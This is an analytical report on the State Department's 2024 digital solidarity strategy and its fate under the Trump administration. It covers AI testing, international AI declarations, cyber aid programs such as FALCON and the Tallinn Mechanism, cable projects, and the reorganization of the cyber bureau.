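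*A New Future for Digital Solidarity?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the profile and the partnership as progress toward the first signpost. Both were useful, but neither was the agreement among governments that the signpost required. The $100 million was also modest for a program meant to reach many countries, since one large data center can cost billions. CSIS was more critical of the strategy as a whole, which it thought lacked concrete steps for adapting American diplomacy to different partners or for dealing with states that ignore the strategy's principles.

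### Testing after January 2025

The first signpost combined agreement on principles for responsible AI, significant investment in testing, and global norms for how people use the technology. Of the three, the testing work remains the most intact.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to examine their models. In November it hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar institutes. Congress had allowed it up to $10 million for its first year, a modest investment.

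In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said the center would support American innovation. The center still tests models under voluntary agreements, focusing on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses AI from rival countries and has a mandate to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The signpost's call for a working institute was therefore met in substance, despite the new name.

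### Agreement on principles

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The White House said the order had imposed unnecessary government control and held back innovation. In a replacement order three days later, Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

The next break came at the Paris AI Action Summit in February. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

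In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House extended the criticism to work by the UN, the OECD and the G7. It complained that too many international efforts had favored burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct" promoting cultural agendas at odds with American values. The Hiroshima Code was an American project as well as a Japanese one, so this came close to rejecting the department's earlier work. The charge of vagueness is fair, but the charge about cultural agendas fits only a few passages on bias and disinformation. The core of the code is about testing, security and reporting.

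The Trump administration offered partners AI products instead of shared principles. Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered that same month, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models and applications, and federal agencies help with financing and diplomacy. The program aims to spread American technology and standards and reduce other countries' dependence on rivals. The 2024 strategy also aimed to compete with Chinese offers, and a poorer country may get more from a working system than from a declaration. But shared principles gave partners at least some say over the terms, while countries that buy a package get only what they can negotiate in the contract.

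### The accord and the Paris Call

In September 2026 Trump returned to something like Biden's first step, a voluntary agreement with AI companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes its four layers of control as controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. The 2024 strategy missed this danger and was less precise about who inside a company should check what.

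The industry accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 had already shown that this preference has limits.

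Biden had followed the company commitments with an international code. In 2026 other governments did the same without the United States. On 9 November President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose signatories cite the Hiroshima process as part of its groundwork. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models and publication of non-sensitive test results in a standard format. They name loss of control as a risk, and developers promise ways to shut down models within their control, including during training.

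Sources differ on the number of signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine governments, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, which Stanciuc does not count. The United States is on neither list, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Three leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, accepted commitments that their government did not endorse.

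Stanciuc reports no American explanation. The most likely one is the administration's dislike of regulation, since the signatories want a predictable regulatory framework, safety standards overseen by national authorities, and clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage. The Paris Call is not especially strict. It calls for outside evaluation only "where appropriate", and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was weak.

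The administration still supports some joint declarations. A week later, Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* described an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, with five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions. This declaration concerns the security of the technology AI depends on, whereas the first signpost was about how people develop and use AI. Many of America's partners have moved closer to a consensus on development and use, but the United States has not joined the latest version.

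American diplomats also now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (Lee, 2026) reports that the State Department's bureau for international organizations changed its wording after Trump told the UN that "artificial" made the technology seem fake. In October the department extended the change to all official communications except legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The change is minor, but it will make shared texts slightly harder to draft.

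### Autonomous weapons

The two administrations differ much less over whether to accept binding limits on weapons than over rules for civilian AI. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty. They work by consensus, so a single government can block a binding text. The United States has preferred nonbinding principles, such as those in the Political Declaration. American officials have long argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons, and the Biden administration also opposed a new treaty.

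## The programs with allies and partners, and what became of them

Nearly all the money the strategy cites was for networks, chips, cables and cyber defense rather than AI. These programs are easier to check than declarations, because observers can see whether a partner got a cable or a repaired computer system. They were also easier to stop, because they needed staff and yearly appropriations.

### Networks and cables

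The department's trusted-supplier test also applies to the contracting company's own suppliers, which should operate mainly in countries with independent courts. But the department conceded that cost usually decides what governments and operators buy, so it tried to bring more competitors into the market and to help pay for their equipment.

Open RAN was the State Department's main hope for more competition among suppliers of mobile network equipment. In most mobile networks, one manufacturer supplies both the radios and the computers that process their signals, and these parts don't work with anyone else's. Open RAN gives the parts common interfaces, so a new supplier needs to make only one of them well, but somebody still has to make the parts work together. The department paid for commercial trials, feasibility studies, training and "reverse trade missions", in which foreign buyers visit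 American suppliers. The department names no operator that gave up a Chinese supplier as a result.

The largest source of money was the $500 million technology security fund from the CHIPS and Science Act. The department planned to use it to help partners write rules for secure networks and to make trusted vendors more competitive.

Digital Invest, a USAID program, used public money to make projects less risky for private investors. Its 13 partners, mostly fund managers and project developers, received $8.45 million from the department and USAID. They raised over $300 million, about $35 for each public dollar, for emerging-market internet and digital finance companies that use secure network equipment. Other investors then added $1.15 billion, bringing the total to roughly $170 for each public dollar.

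These ratios do not show that the public money caused the private investment. If the partners would have raised 90 percent of the $300 million anyway, the program accounts for $30 million, and the ratio falls from about 35 to about 3.5. That would still be a good result, since the program had to cause less than 3 percent of the $300 million to match its cost. But the true share is unknown, and raising capital is not the same as building a network. The department gives no figure for people connected or for sales that Chinese suppliers lost, although reducing those sales was much of the program's purpose.

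With Australia and Japan, the State Department provided over $22 million for the East Micronesia Cable, which a Japanese firm was building. In October 2023 the United States and Australia promised $65 million for future Pacific connections. Another project would use 25,000 kilometers of trunk cable that Google was laying. Governments would pay only for branches to nearby islands, which have too few customers to support their own ocean cable. A second phase would add data centers so that the islands could move government systems to the cloud, according to The Record's *State Department cyber bureau preps funding blitz aimed at boosting allies' defenses*. In December 2024 the cyber bureau reported that a cable had landed in Tuvalu.

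### Holding states to account

The UN framework for responsible state behavior has four parts. States accept that international law applies in cyberspace, observe voluntary norms in peacetime, take practical steps to keep incidents from escalating, and help one another build the capacity to do all this. The department admitted that the norms "are not self-enforcing", so it relied on groups of governments to name and punish violators.

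In September 2019, 27 states pledged to work together to hold violators accountable. The department says the number rose to 39 in July 2021, when NATO, the EU and several other governments condemned China's involvement in the breach of Microsoft Exchange email servers. But the two figures aren't comparable, because the 27 made a general pledge, while 39 is the number of NATO and EU members at the time plus Australia, Japan and New Zealand. NATO and the EU also said less than the department implies. NATO only acknowledged that certain allies had blamed China, and the EU said the hackers had worked from Chinese territory. The EU was more direct in 2022, when it blamed Russia for the attack on the Viasat satellite network.

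The United States and its allies have also declared that their mutual defense treaties can apply to cyberattacks. They did so for the pact with Australia and New Zealand in 2011, NATO in 2014, Japan in 2019 and South Korea in 2023. A cyberattack must rise to the level of an armed attack to trigger these treaties, but the department doesn't define that level. After an Iranian cyberattack in 2022, Albania's prime minister compared the attack to "bombing a country", and his government reportedly considered invoking NATO's Article 5, under which an attack on one member is treated as an attack on all, according to The Cipher Brief's *USAID Cuts Demolish Cyber Assistance to U.S. Allies and Partners* (2025). The response was aid to Albania, American sanctions on Iran and statements of condemnation.

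Coalitions against ransomware and spyware dealt with more routine threats. The ransomware coalition grew from nearly 60 countries in May 2024 to 74 members, though the later figure includes organizations. But the head of Singapore's cyber agency remarks in *Cyber Conundrum* (2026) that almost no American officials came to the coalition's latest annual meeting, the first in five years outside Washington. The United States and ten other countries agreed in March 2023 to counter the misuse of spyware, and six more joined a year later. The department could use sanctions, visa restrictions and export controls against the companies involved. These probably work better on a spyware company, which wants investors and respectable customers, than on a ransomware gang sheltering in Russia.

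CSIS complained that the department proposed no ways to encourage states to follow the rules or to reprimand those that broke them. The claim about reprimands is too strong, because the department lists diplomatic isolation, law enforcement, counter-cyber operations and economic sanctions. It also gives examples of their use, such as the Justice Department's 2023 charges against two people over a Russian-backed campaign against British politicians.

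The department lists penalties but does not explain how much damage would lead to sanctions rather than a statement, how partners would agree on the evidence, or what a state could do to have sanctions lifted. Keeping the threshold for punishment vague makes some sense, since publishing it would tell attackers how much they can get away with. That concern doesn't apply to the conditions for lifting sanctions, and a government that sees no way to end the sanctions has little reason to change.

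State Department officials told GAO that imposing consequences on rule-breakers deters bad behavior. The department's own account of the threats gives little support to this claim. Albania suffered further, though smaller, attacks in 2023 and 2024, and North Korea uses cybercrime to evade existing sanctions.

### Help after an attack

The department presented three countries as models for digital solidarity.

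| | Albania | Costa Rica | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Iranian ransomware and data-wiping software on public networks, July 2022 | Ransomware that disrupted health care, tax collection and customs, from spring 2022 | Russian state operations before and during the invasion of 2022 |
| First help | Technical teams, at the prime minister's request | Rapid support after two major attacks | Shared intelligence before the invasion, then access to commercial cybersecurity companies |
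| Money | Over $50 million from the United States | $25 million from the United States | Over $100 million from the United States, Britain and the EU |
| Longer-term work | Stronger civilian and military networks | A national security operations center; workforce training | The Tallinn Mechanism, which coordinates aid from ten donor countries |

These sums are hard to compare because Ukraine's came from several donors and Albania's included help for military agencies. The attackers also differed. Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023) reports that two Russian criminal gangs, Conti and Hive, claimed the attacks on Costa Rica, whereas Albania and Ukraine faced hostile governments.

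Ukraine had received training and other help for years before the invasion, and its defenders could build on it. The United States announced the $25 million for Costa Rica at the end of March 2023, almost a year after the first attacks there (Watson, 2023, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support*). Fick was among the first foreign officials on the scene in Albania, but he told The Record that "it took months" for the technical aid to follow. The department had been piecing such help together from one-time grants and various legal powers.

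The cyber aid fund, which received $50 million from Congress, was meant to fix this. Together with other accounts, it raised the cyber bureau's foreign aid budget from $17 million to more than $90 million. Fick estimated requests from abroad at about $500 million.

The bureau set up FALCON, a $10 million emergency program that lines up private companies in advance and aims to have them working within 48 hours of a request. It was first used after ransomware struck Costa Rica's state oil company, RECOPE, the day before Thanksgiving in 2024. A small team of officials and contractors arrived in about 36 hours and stayed for roughly ten days. According to The Record's *Costa Rica refinery cyberattack was first deployment for new US response program*, the team removed the intruders, restored data from backups and strengthened the systems, for about $500,000. The attackers had demanded $5 million,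 which Costa Rica refused to pay.

Going from months to 36 hours is a big improvement, and the program could fund about 20 such responses at that price. But RECOPE was a favorable case, because Costa Rica had already received American aid and kept backups on separate servers. Even so, the company's operations were disrupted for days. The account also comes largely from Fick and a Costa Rican minister, who both wanted the next administration to keep FALCON.

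It is less clear that the new cyber aid fund deserves the credit. In its July 2024 call for applicants, the State Department (2024) listed general economic aid and the CHIPS technology security fund as FALCON's funding sources, but not the cyber aid fund.

### The aid freeze

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in new foreign aid spending. Rubio then halted nearly all existing aid, including the cyber bureau's, according to The Record's *Cyber diplomacy funding halted as US issues broad freeze on foreign aid*.

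Costa Rica received a waiver on 4 February. Rubio's reasons were that the country had used American aid effectively and was stopping drugs and criminals (VOA, 2025). He also praised its firmness toward companies backed by the Chinese government. FALCON survived too, and a department spokesperson called it "a crucial tool for advancing our economic and national security". But The Cipher Brief's *How Trump's Foreign Aid Freeze Could Set Back U.S. Cybersecurity* reports that the freeze shut down much of the cyber aid fund. The work that stopped included cyberattack exercises, help with moving national data to the cloud, and a project to help governments choose safe vendors for undersea cables.

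Ukraine lost more when the administration withdrew its pledge to the Tallinn Mechanism, roughly half of the 200 million euros collected. The department said it was reviewing cyber aid to find the projects that "can best advance President Trump's goals". Greg Rattray, who runs a coalition of companies helping Ukraine, hoped for a more strategic version of the mechanism because Ukrainians had found it hard to use. Their difficulty is a good reason to reform the mechanism, but it does little to justify withdrawing half the money during a war.

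The administration also dismantled USAID, which closed as a separate agency in July 2025. In The Cipher Brief, Annie Fixler and Johanna Yang of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, counted more than $175 million in canceled USAID cyber programs. One was a $95 million IBM contract to train staff and protect infrastructure in Albania, Moldova, Kosovo and other countries, so Albania, one of the strategy's models, lost part of its longer-term help. Fixler and Yang thought regional offices had often ignored global cyber priorities under the old system, and they wanted the cyber bureau to take over the aid.

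### Dividing the cyber bureau

On 11 July 2025 the State Department fired nine to 11 of the cyber bureau's staff, including five of the eight people who handled relations with particular countries and regions, according to Cybersecurity Dive, an industry news site. It also reassigned the bureau's acting head, Jennifer Bachus. The department moved the security division, which coordinates responses to attacks and works on UN norms, to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. The digital freedom office effectively closed. The cyber bureau kept its aid managers and its work on internet governance, standards and the digital economy, but it now reports to the under secretary for economic growth instead of the deputy secretary.

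The department said many of the offices it was closing were outdated, duplicative or had strayed from their purpose. The complaint about duplication had some merit, since the cyber bureau and the separate technology envoy's office had overlapped on AI. But the reorganization also split related work between offices. For example, the diplomats who handle major attacks and the staff who manage FALCON's aid now work in different bureaus. Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, called the changes "short-sighted and illogical" and predicted turf wars.

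Senator Angus King, who had co-chaired the commission that first recommended the bureau, told Nextgov/FCW that narrowing the bureau to economic issues would contradict the law (*State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg*). His objection is stronger on the division of duties than on the reporting line, because the secretary may change the reporting line after consulting Congress.

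The Bureau of Emerging Threats formally opened in March 2026 under Anny Vu, a career diplomat. According to Computer Weekly, it covers cyberattacks, weapons in space and the misuse of technologies such as AI. A month earlier, Vu had called for "imposing real costs" on attackers, The Record reported in *US needs to impose ‘real costs’ on bad actors* (2026). This sounds like an answer to CSIS, but Vu did not specify which acts would bring which costs. A bureau devoted to threats may well pursue penalties more energetically than its predecessor did, but it will have less to offer governments seeking help with a cable.

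The cyber bureau had no Senate-confirmed head for more than a year and a half. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady, a federal telecommunications official, 51–47 as part of a package of more than 70 nominees. In *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, Matishak (2026) thought it unclear how much influence Cassady would have after the reorganization. Cassady had told senators that the United States should work with "trusted partners" on secure, resilient and open digital systems, which is close to the language of the 2024 strategy.

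### Withdrawal from international bodies

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organizations, including three that work on cyber issues. The strategy had relied on two of the three. It described the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which the United States helped found, as the place to match countries that needed help with suitable aid programs. The Freedom Online Coalition, which the United States chaired in 2023, was one of its main channels for defending rights online. The strategy did not mention the third, a European center for countering hybrid threats such as disinformation combined with sabotage.

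The White House gave no separate reason for leaving each body, and its general list of reasons included waste and threats to American sovereignty. Vu said the aim was to remove redundancies. In Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*, Painter replies that the forum exists partly to prevent duplication among donors. He also argues that it serves American security, because attackers often route their operations through poorly defended countries. Painter is not a neutral source, since he helped launch the forum and later led it, but it is hard to see how a coordinating body is redundant unless another body does the same work. He notes that the United States remains in many other cyber organizations.

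### Signposts two to four

The department largely achieved the shared principles on cables that the second signpost called for. In September 2024 the United States, the EU and more than a dozen other governments endorsed a joint statement in New York on securing undersea cables and choosing trustworthy suppliers. No comparable agreement followed on the cloud, where the dispute over sovereignty has worsened. The aid freeze also stopped projects meant to help poorer countries use the cloud.

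The third signpost, a permanent UN forum on cyber security with a practical agenda, has the best result. On 11 July 2025 UN members agreed by consensus to create one, called the Global Mechanism, to start work in 2026. One of its two specialist groups deals with particular security challenges and the other with building states' capacity, which is very nearly what the United States had wanted. However, the forum works by consensus, so Russia or China can block a decision, and governments can object to the participation of companies and civil society groups. On the day UN members adopted the agreement, the State Department fired its cyber diplomats, including Liesyl Franz, the senior official for international cyberspace security, although she had a right of appeal.

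The fourth signpost, on the aid fund, is mostly unmet. FALCON showed that American help can arrive within two days, but the fund was also supposed to build lasting defenses and lead host countries to invest more of their own money. The freeze halted much of the work on defenses before anyone could measure whether host countries were investing more.

Some money is still available for narrower purposes. In 2025 the State Department offered up to $25 million for a technology project under its existing connectivity partnership, with the stated goal of advancing American interests. The department's *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption (FAIIA)*, a 2026 call for applicants, offers $4 million that Congress appropriated for 2024. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026* directs cybersecurity aid to Costa Rica, Guatemala,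 Paraguay and Peru, particularly to defend against threats from China.
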